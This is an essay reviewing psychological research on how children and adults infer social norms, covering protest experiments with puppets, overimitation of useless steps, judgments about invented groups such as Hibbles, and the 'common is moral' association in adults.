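Schmidt and Rakoczy describe this as a violation of Hume's Law, since the children go from what someone did to what everyone ought to do. But the children may have made a more ordinary, factual mistake. They may have wrongly believed that there was a set way to push snail shells, and objected because they assumed that people should do things the set way. Protest doesn't show which mistake they made, because a child who objects has both detected a norm, rightly or wrongly, and endorsed it.

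Whether the children were mistaken depends on what they had seen before. If nine in ten of the deliberate actions a child sees adults take with unfamiliar objects turn out to be the usual way of using them, she should be about 90% sure that the next one is too, unless she has evidence otherwise. She should be less sure if the object is junk from a trash bag, but a child whose parents save egg cartons for craft projects may not see it as junk. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, argue more generally that research on children's norm learning has judged bias by an ill-suited standard.

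Three-year-olds can also be strict about what counts as a rule. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, a child and several puppets discussed how to play a game. Children enforced a rule when everyone had agreed to it. If anyone dissented, even against a 90% majority, they did not treat the rule as binding on anybody, including those who had agreed. Yet children of the same age accepted a rule from one stranger with a snail shell in the trash-bag experiment, possibly because nobody there disagreed. A dissenter is direct evidence that there is no settled rule, whereas a single action that nobody reacts to gives children no reason to change their starting assumption.

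### Rules of their own

Even if children assume that adults' actions follow rules, they might treat their own inventions as mere play. *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. The researchers asked each child to think of a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then arrived and played with it the "wrong" way.

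Some five-year-olds had worked with the puppets to devise a way of playing, others had devised it alone and then played it with the puppets, and others had both devised and played it alone. All three groups protested at similar rates. Three-year-olds also protested, but less often. In both age groups, protest did not appear to depend on whether the experimenter had asked for a game with rules or just for a way to play.

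Wolf and colleagues conclude that children are promiscuous about their own norms as well as those of adults. But their measure hardly changed with whether there was a group or any mention of rules, so it may not reflect beliefs about rules. A child who has just invented a way of playing may feel that it belongs to her, and object as she would if someone scribbled on her drawing. The wording of the objections is better evidence of what children believe about rules. In an earlier study that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, five-year-olds who had worked out together how to operate a device taught newcomers with phrases such as "One should do it like this!", as if they had discovered the method instead of inventing it.

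### What "we" do and what "I" like

Children who saw a rule in every action would have trouble telling rules from preferences. Li, Britvan and Tomasello tested whether children treat the two differently in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021). They invited 104 American children aged about three and a half to prepare a pretend tea party at Duke University. Each child first chose a favorite from four snacks, and did the same for cups, plates and teas. Then someone on a video call recommended a different, usually less appealing item, such as vegetables instead of a donut. Sometimes the person said, "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack." Other times the person said, "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack."

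Children switched from their own choice to the recommended item in 28% of trials with the first wording and about 18% with the second. The difference was similar whether the caller was an adult or a six-year-old girl, which suggests that the children were not just obeying adults. But the girl was almost twice their age, and an adult in the room repeated what she said.

The first sentence states only a descriptive norm. The researchers deliberately left out "should", so some children gave up a donut because of what people at Duke supposedly always do. But the two sentences also differ in several other ways. The first uses "we" and "always" and refers to a kind of snack, while the second uses "I" and "today" and refers to one particular snack. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Even when they heard the norm, children kept their own choice or had already wanted the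 recommended item in nearly three quarters of trials.

At the end, a puppet ignored the recommendations, and children protested only 6% of the time. This is surprising, because the tea party children had been told plainly what their group always does, while the German children had only seen a man push a block. One reason may be that most of the tea party children had not followed the recommendations themselves. In the German experiment too, children who had not copied the man almost never protested. Whatever the reason, a failure to protest is poor evidence that a child sees no norm.

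### Surprise, helpfulness and pleasing adults

A child who has just seen a block pushed across a board may be startled when the puppet Max tilts the board instead. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) develops this idea into the main alternative to the view that protest shows a grasp of rules. In her account, people and other animals like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected. Children also expect a smile or a warm feeling when they copy adults, because adults have rewarded them for it before. When Max does something else, the child feels bad and tries to bring the familiar action back. Children have learned to do this with what Heyes calls "pushy words", such as "No!", "Stop!" and "must", which get other people to change what they are doing. Heyes thinks this explanation is more likely than an understanding of rules, since the children saw one person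 act once and had no evidence that anyone else did the same or approved.

Several experiments rule out a simple version of this explanation. In the daxing experiment, children objected more to the same action when the puppet was playing the game than when she wasn't. In a follow-up, three-year-olds objected to an action at the table where it was wrong but not at the table where it was fine. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) had a puppet say whether it was joining an activity or opting out before it broke a rule, and concluded that three-year-olds understand that people can opt out of conventional practices but not of moral ones. But expectations can also depend on the situation, so a child may expect different actions at different tables without thinking of either as a rule.

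The 2011 experiment is harder for Heyes to explain. Children saw the same action whether the man looked sure of himself or puzzled, so it should have been about equally familiar, but they protested more than twice as often when he looked sure. Heyes can reply that adults have rewarded children mostly for copying people who act without hesitation. That reply does not work for the rules that children made up themselves, because they had no adult to copy. Familiarity could explain those rules, since the children were used to their own way of playing. Heyes can therefore explain both results, but only by using a different part of her account for each.

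Children's treatment of outsiders is also open to both readings. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that three-year-olds protested more when a member of their own group broke a conventional norm than when an outsider did, but protested equally when the norm was moral. They may understand that conventional norms apply only to their own group, or they may be reacting to behavior they didn't expect. In a special issue introduced by Paulus and Schmidt in *The early development of the normative mind*, Liberman and colleagues found that children from the age of three expect their own group to keep conventional norms and outsiders to be likelier to break them, but don't expect the same of moral norms until about seven. Three-year-olds therefore protest more at the violations they expect less.

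Better evidence against surprise as the explanation comes from an experiment on language, in which an actor's behavior did not match a speaker's words. Three-year-olds corrected the speaker if the speaker had been describing what the actor was doing, but corrected the actor if the speaker had been giving an order. The mismatch was the same in both cases, so merely disliking mismatches would not explain why the children corrected different people. The experiment shows that three-year-olds can treat something as a mistake and not just as unexpected, but it does not show that they did so when a puppet pushed a snail shell the wrong way.

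Preschoolers may not fully separate what is common from what is required. Shtulman and Phillips, in the same special issue, found that preschoolers judged physically unlikely events to be immoral and immoral behavior to be impossible. Even babies connect conformity with approval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, found that 11-month-olds' pupil responses indicated surprise when others disapproved of someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of someone who behaved differently. Babies could learn this from how people usually react, without thinking that anyone ought to conform.

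Heyes proposes two experiments that would test her account directly. In one, researchers would make the puppet's action as familiar to the child as the adult's. She would expect children to protest less. In the other, researchers would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. She would expect these children to protest when the puppet *copies* the adult. If children are applying a rule, neither change should make much difference.

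Children may also have wanted to help the puppet. This is plausible in the daxing experiment, where the puppet had said she wanted to play and was getting it wrong. It is less plausible with Max, who had announced no such plan and whose block ended up in the gutter anyway. But the coders counted handing Max the "missing" suction cup as protest, and this could easily have been help, especially after a warm-up in which adults asked for such help. Other children complained indignantly to the adult that Max had not used an object, which is hard to interpret as an attempt to help. Even a child who helps Max by showing him how to do it properly must already believe that there is a proper way. Helpfulness would therefore weaken the evidence that children endorse a norm more than the evidence that they think one exists.

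Finally, children may have guessed what the experimenter wanted. But in the 2011 experiment, the adult turned away and pretended to write while Max acted, and children protested just as often when the man had never looked at them. Children who enforced methods they had invented themselves were not defending an adult's method either. Still, when three- and four-year-olds saw an adult and another child use objects in different ways, they objected if a puppet followed the child, but not if it followed the adult. They may have thought that adults are more likely to know the rules, or they may have wanted to please the adult.

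### Real peers in eight societies

Much of this research used puppets and took place in Germany or the United States. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, instead observed 376 children aged five to eight in eight small- and large-scale societies. Children learned the rules of a sorting game and then watched another child play. In all eight societies, they intervened more often when the other child seemed to break the rules than when the other child followed them. Their corrections also predicted whether the other child switched to the observer's way of sorting.

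How often children stepped in, and how, varied across societies. A researcher quoted in Medical Xpress's *Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies across cultures* (2021) said that rural children protested as much as urban children or even more. The team had expected fewer direct corrections in small rural communities, where everyone knows everyone and people can rely on reputation to keep others in line. Culture may affect younger children's reactions too. Paulus and Schmidt describe a study by Gampe and Daum in which bicultural three-year-olds' responses to broken game rules, such as protesting or asking questions, were related to their parents' cultural values.

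These results make it unlikely that only Western children enforce rules, or that children do so only in sessions with puppets. They do not show that children everywhere infer rules from a single action, because the children in all eight societies had learned the rules beforehand and were at least two years older than those in the trash-bag experiment. The ability to infer rules without instruction may matter most outside the West, where, as Schmidt and Rakoczy point out, children see even more actions that nobody explains to them.

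## Why do children copy steps that do nothing?

Some of the actions that nobody explains to children have no visible use, such as a grandmother tapping a jar twice before she unscrews the lid. To someone trying to infer norms, a useless step is in one way more informative than a useful one, because convenience can't explain it. Convenience could explain the clean coffee cups in an office, for example, but not the tap. The tap may be how her family opens jars, but it may also be only her habit, or she may wrongly believe that it loosens the lid.

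Psychologists call it *overimitation* when a child who can see that the tapping does nothing taps the jar too. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, defines it as imitating actions that are perceivably unnecessary for the goal. Copying a step whose effect the child cannot see is a sensible precaution, and the review classes it as learning how an object works. The definition also excludes odd methods that do work, such as pressing a switch with one's forehead. Some researchers dislike the term because it suggests that children add something of their own, when they actually copy very precisely.

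### A clear box and an opaque one

Horner and Whiten (2005) ran the first systematic test of this in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They built two boxes that worked the same way, one opaque and one clear. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath it. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The hole in the top led only to a barrier, which an observer could see in the clear box but not in the opaque one.

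Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched this routine three times before their first attempt. Half of them began with the opaque box and put a median of 59% of their pokes into the useless hole. The median fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. The other half began with the clear box, where the median was zero, and still mostly ignored the hole when they got the opaque box. In separate tests with rakes, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, so they probably understood why poking the barrier was pointless.

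Sixteen children aged three and four, from two Scottish nurseries, copied the useless step with both an opaque box and a transparent one. Those who started with the opaque box put 71% of their pokes into the useless hole, and 80% when they moved on to the transparent box.

The children may have thought that copying was the point of the game, which is what a different group had told the experimenter in a pilot study. In the main experiment, she therefore told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The children copied her anyway, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which removed the evidence that they had copied. They were evidently not performing for an audience, although an adult who repeats a routine three times may still give the impression that she wants it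 done that way.

Horner and Whiten suggested that children pay more attention than chimpanzees to what people do and intend, and less to the outcome. They contrasted their findings with an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds left out an action after the adult had said "Oops". Children in the trash-bag experiment also did not infer a rule from an action that looked accidental.

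### Warnings, hurry and a missing connector

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behavior and proposed that it comes from a mistake about cause and effect. Children grow up among tools whose workings they cannot see, and they would learn faster if they assumed that everything an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object helps make it work. If children make this assumption automatically, they should keep copying useless steps even when they have good reason to stop.

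The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of transparent containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then brought out an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, performed a useless step and a useful one to get a toy turtle out, and left the room, having told the children to get the turtle out however they liked.

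Children often copied the useless step, and those who had done best in training copied it as often as the rest. Another 62 children had to get the turtles out without a demonstration, and few of them touched the useless parts. Compared with these children, those who had seen the adult operate a useless part had 147, 22 and 5 times the odds of doing so themselves on the three objects.

Afterwards, the experimenter told the children that the study was over, pretended to be in a rush, and asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the objects. It fell sharply on the third, but children still operated the useless part four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration. In another experiment, with 29 children, a direct warning not to do anything "silly and extra" did not significantly reduce copying.

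These findings show that the copying is persistent, but they are weaker evidence that hurry and warnings have no effect. The hurried test of each object included only about 30 children, so it could easily have missed a real drop in copying. For one of the two objects where copying supposedly held steady, the reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, close to the usual threshold for significance.

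The strongest evidence that children copy useless steps because they mistakenly think the steps are necessary came from an experiment with an object in two halves. An adult performed the useless step on one half and the useful step on the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless step. When the halves stood apart, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even babies expect that one object cannot move another without touching it, so the gap should have ruled out a causal connection. Children who copied merely because they enjoyed it could have copied the useless step just as easily when the halves were apart.

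### Three explanations

Suppose a woman taps on a box, opens its door and takes out a toy. A child who copies the tapping may mistakenly think it helps open the door. She may want to please the woman or be like her. Or she may have inferred a norm, and think tapping is part of a larger activity, just as kicking the ball is part of soccer. Carrying the ball into the goal would be easier, but it would break the rules.

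The child taps the box under all three explanations, so copying alone cannot show which is right. They predict different reactions when a puppet opens the door without tapping and takes out the toy. A causally confused child has just learned that tapping is unnecessary, so she should stop doing it and has no reason to complain about the puppet. A child who wants to be like the woman may keep tapping, but has no obvious reason to care whether the puppet does. Only a child who has inferred a norm should object to the puppet skipping the tap.

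| Explanation | Copies the step at first | Keeps copying after the puppet succeeds without it | Objects after the puppet succeeds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Yes | No | No |
| Affiliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief in a norm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The timing of the objection is crucial because a confused child might also object before the door opens, to warn the puppet that its attempt won't work. The affiliation account could also explain objections after the door opens if children believed that everyone should be like the woman. But a child who believes this has inferred a norm, even if she inferred it because she likes the woman.

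### Objections after the bell has rung

In 2012, Ben Kenward published the first evidence that preschoolers criticize someone for leaving out a useless step. In *Why do children overimitate?* (2013), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy then tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. They recorded what the children copied, whether they protested, and what they said when asked if a puppet had acted correctly.

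Each child played three games. In one, a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell, and the useless step was to turn a clock hand on a separate box. For half the children, the demonstration emphasized the method. The experimenter first showed them how to ring the bell, then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", and performed both steps. The other children saw the same two steps, but she said only that she would ring the bell. The child then took a turn while the experimenter looked away. Next, a puppet took two turns, one with the useless step and one without it, and the bell rang both times. The child then took a second turn.

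Every child copied the useless step at least once before seeing the puppet play, and all but one did so at least once afterwards. The rate fell between the two turns but remained high. Causal confusion does not easily explain this, because the children had just heard the bell ring without the step. The useless parts were also physically separate from the rest of the game, so children sometimes copy despite such a gap, although it had prevented copying in Lyons and colleagues' experiment.

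When the puppet left out the step, children protested in 29% of trials, and about half of the children protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when it included the step. The researchers counted as protest only clear orders and statements about how one must do the task, and 84% of these protests used the language of rules. Children protested more often after the demonstration that emphasized the method, and this was still true when the researchers counted only protests made after the bell had rung.

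The children's judgments depended on their age. A child who guessed would call the puppet wrong for leaving out the step *and* right for including it 25% of the time. Five-year-olds gave this pair of answers more often than that after either demonstration. Three-year-olds did not, and mostly said the puppet was right both times. They may have found the question hard, since children this age often protest at mistakes they fail to identify in words.

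However, the children who protested about "daxing" may have meant only that the puppet wasn't doing what it had announced. If someone says she is going to play soccer and then picks up the ball, an onlooker may object that this isn't soccer, without thinking that anybody has to play soccer. The children who heard only about ringing bells are more revealing, because the puppet did ring the bells, as it said it would. They protested less, but some still did, and five-year-olds in this group tended to call the omission a mistake. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children jumped to conclusions, and call this promiscuous normativity.

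The procedure may also have encouraged children to look for mistakes. The puppet made errors in a warm-up, and the experimenter asked after each of its turns whether it had played correctly. This could have made children protest more overall, but it does not explain why they objected almost only when the puppet left something out.

### Changing the task

If children think of a useless step as a rule of the activity they were shown, they should skip it when they are doing something else. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, tested this with 32 children of about four and a half. In one task, the experimenter put two loose pieces into a puzzle. She then demonstrated "daxing", which meant performing a useless step before turning over a transparent cup to get another piece. Afterwards she asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece. Each child did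 several tasks and received both kinds of instruction.

Children performed the useless step in 74% of trials when the experimenter asked them to dax, but in only 29% when she asked for the result. If they had thought the step helped free the puzzle piece, they would have needed it in both cases. Even when she asked only for the result, children who performed the step explained in six of the 17 cases that they were daxing.

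In a second experiment, 30 other children watched a puppet leave out the step. Of the 15 children who had heard the puppet say it would dax, 7 protested at least once, compared with 2 of the 15 who had heard it say it would not dax but would collect a puzzle piece. The paper reports this difference as just statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The difference agrees with the 2013 results but would not be convincing on its own.

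The researchers also found no correlation between how often individual children copied the step and how often they protested. This is only weak evidence that copying and protest have different causes, because children copied in 85% of trials, which left so little variation between them that a correlation would have been hard to detect. In the 2011 experiment with the block and the suction cup, where many children did not copy the man, copying and protest were associated.

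In 2016, members of the same group tested a useless step that, in some trials, destroyed a valuable item belonging to someone else. In those trials, children copied the step much less often and criticized others less for leaving it out. They still copied the destructive step more when the experimenter had presented it as part of a conventional activity than as a way to get a result. The children seem to have weighed the rules of a game against the harm of following them, which an automatic mistake about causes would not explain.

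### Other reasons to copy

Causal mistakes still explain some overimitation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out that transparent objects are not always easy to understand, and that children misjudge which actions matter even with very simple objects. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021), children copy less when the adult uses different tools for the useless step and the useful one. Children who have just seen a tool open a box may think that whatever else the adult did with it was useful too. The same study concludes that children also copy more after trying and failing themselves.

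However, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* also found that children who copied a useless step rated it as more irrational than children who left it out did, so it's very unlikely that they copied it because they thought it worked.

The evidence for affiliation is mixed. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank that Keupp and colleagues describe, one adult performed a useless step and another left it out. Children then performed the step when they were with the first adult and skipped it when with the second. They may have wanted to please whoever was there, or thought that each adult had her own way of playing. Keupp and colleagues propose separating these explanations by having a child take part in an activity that requires the whole sequence, alongside a partner who skips the useless step. A child who wants to please the partner should skip it too, while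 a child following a norm should perform it.

In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied antisocial and prosocial adults equally, and preferred the prosocial adults only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. If children copied mainly to bond with someone, they should have copied the prosocial adults more even when they knew only one way. Liking someone may therefore affect which method a child chooses without being the reason she copies the only method she has seen.

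People also copy strangers whom they have no reason to please. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor took a reward out of the box, including some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step when they tried the box, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had set out to teach them. This result partly addresses the concern raised by Hoehl and colleagues that a playful setting and a wish to do well may make children copy more in the laboratory than at home. But people may expect an exhibit to have a proper procedure, much as they expect a game to have rules.

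### Age and culture

Children under two often skip useless steps, but copying becomes more common through the preschool years. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschoolers do. If people copied mainly because they were confused about which steps were needed, copying should decline with age, because adults understand simple boxes better than four-year-olds. People probably copy more as they grow up because they learn how many pointless-looking actions, such as clinking glasses before drinking, matter to others.

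Older children also seem more selective about whom they copy. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children aged four to seven saw one person use an inefficient method on a box and another use a better one. Six- and seven-year-olds copied the inefficient method more when they learned that the person using it had been taught how to do it, and when the box was opaque. Neither factor affected the younger children.

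Overimitation also occurs in children outside the West. In 2010, Nielsen and Tomaselli found it in Bushman children in the Kalahari. Some had already worked out an efficient way to get a reward by themselves, but switched to a method with useless steps after an adult demonstrated it. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reports that boys copied useless steps more than girls did in several cultures.

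However, Berl and Hewlett reported in 2015 that children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin, rarely copied useless steps, although Aka adults copied them more often. Such copying may therefore depend partly on what children are used to learning from adults. The results do not show which motive was weaker in the Aka children, because the researchers measured copying but not protest.

### How much of this is norm inference?

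Many children who copy a useless step have inferred a norm, but researchers cannot tell how many from copying alone. In the 2013 experiment, children copied the step about equally often whether the demonstration emphasized the method or the result. When it emphasized the method, however, they protested more and were more likely to call skipping the step a mistake. Something other than a firm belief in a norm must have kept copying so common when the demonstration emphasized the result. Nearly all the children copied the step, and only about half ever protested, but counting protests is not a good way to estimate how many saw a norm either, because a child may see one and say nothing.

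Copying may require less confidence than protest. Suppose a child thinks there is a norm with probability p. Let c be the downside of performing the step, such as time and effort, and L the disapproval she would face for skipping it if there were a norm. She does better to copy when p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/L. If disapproval is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary tap, she should tap the box even if she is only 6% sure there is a norm, but at 6% she has little reason to tell a puppet that it is playing the game wrong. If the step would break something she values half as much as she fears disapproval, she should perform it only if she is more than 50% sure. This would explain why children copied less when the step had a larger downside.

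## When does what a group does become what its members should do?

A child who copies her grandmother's tap on the jar lid is learning from one person, but children also form beliefs about what whole groups do, often without hearing a rule or seeing anybody break one. In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, the psychologist Steven Roberts gives an example from his childhood. He had reluctantly agreed to untangle a Barbie doll's hair for his sister when his best friend ran over yelling, "You play with dolls!" Roberts punched him. Both boys believed that boys don't play with dolls and treated this as a standard that Roberts had failed to meet. People tend to judge that members of a group should do what the group does, which psychologists call the *descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency*.

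In everyday life, it is rarely clear where such a judgment comes from. The friend may have been told by an adult that dolls are for girls, or he may have seen other children tease a boy for playing with one. Researchers therefore invent groups that no child has heard of and give them harmless habits.

### Hibbles and Glerks

Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho published the main experiments in 2017. The participants were adults and children aged four to six, seven to nine, and ten to thirteen. They learned about two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, whose names Partington and colleagues later used for their islanders. The groups ate different foods, spoke different languages, listened to different music and played different games. Participants then evaluated individual members who either conformed to their group or did not, such as a Hibble who played with the toys that Glerks usually play with.

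Children thought that members of an invented group, the Hibbles, should behave like other Hibbles and that it was bad not to, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. This disapproval weakened with age, and adults did not share it. Children disapproved whether the Hibbles were competing or cooperating with a second group, so rivalry does not explain the disapproval. Roberts and colleagues repeated the work in China in a 2018 study and found the same tendency, though not to exactly the same degree.

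Nobody in these experiments said that Hibbles disapprove of Glerk music. The children had only a descriptive norm about a matter of taste, so they seem to have mistaken what is common for what is required. But the wording may have encouraged them. The researchers introduced the habits with sentences such as "Hibbles listen to this kind of music", and adults often use sentences of this form to state rules. A parent who says "We don't throw food" to a child who is throwing peas is telling the child to stop. A child who has heard many such sentences could reasonably take one about Hibbles as a rule too, in which case her mistake would be about what the speaker meant.

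The researchers also tried introducing the characters as individuals, with sentences such as "This one listens to this kind of music". Children who heard this were significantly more likely to say that a later character could listen to whatever it wanted.

Children can know what a group does without thinking that its members should do it. Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, asked 303 adults and children aged four to nine about people whose beliefs differed from those of their group. The belief concerned a fact in one study, an opinion in another and an ideology in a third. Participants mostly disapproved of the person who disagreed, but younger children did not disapprove when the belief was about a fact or an ideology. The researchers suggest that these children put truth ahead of the group's norm. For example, if a group believed that fish live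 in trees, a five-year-old would presumably side with a member who disagreed. Young children may therefore rely on the group's standard mainly when they know of no other, as with unfamiliar music.

### Animals that behave unlike their kind

*Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports a study of 747 people, made up of adults and children aged four to nine. They judged individuals who behaved unlike the rest of their group, which was either an invented animal species or an invented social group. Children said that this behavior was wrong in both cases. This suggests that the tendency to treat what a group does as what its members should do doesn't come from children's social lives, for example from loyalty to their own groups or a fear of being left out. If it did, children should not apply it to creatures that have no customs.

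This is good evidence against a purely social cause, but it also raises a doubt about what children mean by "wrong". A vet may say that something is wrong with a dog that won't eat, without blaming the dog. Children who call a Hibble's behavior wrong may sometimes mean that it is a faulty Hibble, which is milder than moral condemnation. They may also have thought of the animals as small people with their own customs, as many picture books encourage, in which case their judgments could still have a social origin.

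The judgments also depended on whether participants saw the pictured individuals as representative of a coherent category. A child who sees three striped birds eating red berries may think that this is how striped birds live, or that these three happened to find a berry bush. Only the first belief gives her a standard that a fourth bird could fail to meet. The sentences about Hibbles may work the same way, since "Hibbles listen to this kind of music" presents the listeners as typical of their kind, unlike "This one listens to this kind of music."

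### One individual and one action

The children who heard about "this one" were fairly tolerant of characters who differed from it. The three-year-olds in the trash-bag experiment also had a single individual to learn from, but they objected after seeing that stranger push a snail shell with a piece of wood. The two studies differed in almost every other way, too.

| | Trash-bag experiment | Characters introduced as individuals |
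|---|---|---|
| What the child saw | An adult deliberately doing something with an object | A character with a taste in things such as music or toys |
| What the researchers recorded | Whether the child objected to a puppet unprompted | Whether the child said it was OK to differ |
| Age of the child | 3 | 4 and over |

What the child saw probably matters most. One deliberate action can be fair evidence of how people use an object. But musical tastes differ even within a family, so a child who hears that "this one" likes a song has no reason to think that others must like it. In the animal study's terms, the adult with the snail shell may seem more representative than the person who likes the song. Reasoning this way can be rational, as Partington and colleagues argue about norm learning in general.

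Results also depend on how researchers measure a child's beliefs. The three-year-olds in Keupp and colleagues' games showed that a child can object to what a puppet does and still call it correct when asked. Protest studies count the children who speak up, who may be a minority, whereas an average rating includes those who see nothing wrong. The children who heard about "this one" were less negative than those who heard about Hibbles, but some of them may still have disapproved.

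Age may add to the difference. Disapproval of odd Hibbles was strongest in the youngest children, so three-year-olds might have been stricter still.

Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan (2023), in *Is the majority always right?*, came closer to a fair comparison by recording protest in children who had watched either a group or lone individuals. They showed 180 German four- and five-year-olds videos of other children dropping balls into a box with three colored tubes. Sixty saw three children use the same tube. Another 60 saw the same, plus a fourth child who dropped three balls into a different tube. The remaining 60 saw only two children, each dropping three balls into a tube of their own. Three puppets then took turns, each choosing a different tube.

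Of the 60 children who watched the unanimous group, 16 objected to a puppet at least once, and they objected more when a puppet used a tube nobody had used than when it used the group's tube. Of the 60 who watched two lone children, 8 objected. Roberts's findings would predict a difference in this direction, but a simple test of 16 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance.

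The dissenter had a larger effect. When the group was unanimous, 78% of children used its tube themselves, but only 38% did when they had also seen the dissenter, and 48% used the dissenter's tube instead. About as many children protested as before, but they no longer agreed on what the rule was. Some corrected puppets that followed the group, others corrected puppets that followed the dissenter, and a few told the puppets that both tubes were fine.

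The experimenter had promised these children a surprise if they and the puppets all used "the correct color", so the children knew there was a right answer and had only to work out what it was. This may be why they instructed the puppets about equally often in all three conditions, even after seeing two children contradict each other. They would also lose the surprise if a puppet chose the wrong color, so some of their objections may have been about winning it. The experiment is better evidence of how children work out what a rule requires than of when they decide that one exists.

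The findings about one action and one individual are therefore compatible. The number of people a child has watched seems to matter less than whether she thinks their behavior shows how a kind of person behaves or how a thing is done. Researchers could test this directly by showing children of the same age the same action, performed by one person or by several, and recording both the children's objections and their answers to questions.

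### Adults and questionable acts

Adults did not condemn Hibbles for behaving like Glerks, but their moral judgments are still related to what they think is common. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021), more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how common and how justified eight questionable acts were, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought an act was more common than others did tended to find it more justified. Each person also tended to find the acts they thought common more justified than the acts they thought rare. Both associations were somewhat stronger among less religious people. The researchers had expected this because less religious people are less likely to take their moral judgments from religious authorities.

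These associations do not show that frequency changes moral judgments. People who cheat on their taxes have a motive both to excuse it and to believe that everybody does it. And if people mostly avoid what they think is wrong, the acts they condemn most will be rarer. Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide how common an act appears.

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which participants judged both selfish and generous behavior to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare. The result for selfish behavior is more telling, because people have other reasons to consider generosity moral. The researchers called this rule of thumb the "common is moral" heuristic. Lindström told Karolinska Institutet (2017) that it could explain why moral attitudes change over time, for example toward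 public goods. That is plausible, but argument, law and self-interest also change a society's attitudes, and these experiments did not examine them.

Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found in 2015 that people strongly associate "common" with "moral", even without thinking about it. They used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two concepts share a response key. In further experiments, participants inferred that common behavior was approved of and that approved behavior was common. They also mixed up the two kinds of information when they tried to recall it, and information about frequency affected their own moral judgments. Because of such recall errors, someone who learns norms secondhand may read that most people do something and later remember reading that most people think one should.

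Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured how people's views of an act change when they learn how common it is. The six studies, with a total of 2,671 participants from American platforms, used stories about acts that concerned convention (such as talking in a library), fairness (cheating on a test), harm (stealing a coworker's lunch) or preference (wearing socks with sandals). In the five main studies, participants rated on 100-point scales how much others would approve of an act, how moral they and other people thought it was, and how likely they were to do it. They then answered ten trivia questions, learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story did it, and gave their ratings again.

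Ratings rose when the act was common and fell when it was uncommon, but the rise was larger. From the third study onward, the researchers used only negative acts, because ratings of the positive ones were already close to the top of the scale. The rise may have been larger because participants already assumed that few people steal a coworker's lunch, and so learned little from "20%" and much more from "80%".

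Some participants may also have moved the slider because they thought the researchers expected them to. They saw the same stories twice, and the percentage was the only new information. But trying to please the researchers would not easily explain why ratings moved more for fairness and convention than for harm and preferences. Deutchman and colleagues had predicted the smaller effect for harm and preferences, because Bicchieri's theory does not treat personal preferences or moral rules against harm as conditional on what others do.

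Participants also changed their beliefs about what *others* consider moral more than they changed their own moral judgments, so much of the effect is norm detection. If four in five students in a class cheat on a test, a participant can reasonably infer that the class takes a relaxed view of cheating. It is less clear why the participant should then personally think better of cheating, though many did to a lesser extent.

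These results are consistent with the finding that adults tolerate unusual Hibbles, because the studies asked different questions. Roberts, Gelman and Ho asked whether someone does wrong by not doing what the group does. The other experiments with adults mostly asked whether an act seems better, or less bad, when many people do it. A person can think cheating is more excusable where 80% of students cheat without thinking that the other 20% should cheat too. Adults may treat common behavior as more acceptable without treating it as compulsory, while young children more readily treat it as both.

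Children's judgments of ordinary behavior partly resemble those of adults. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, tested 234 American children aged six to nine. On average, learning that a behavior was common influenced their ratings more than learning that it was uncommon, except for personal preferences. But children who were asked both before and after learning how common a behavior was did not consistently change their answers.

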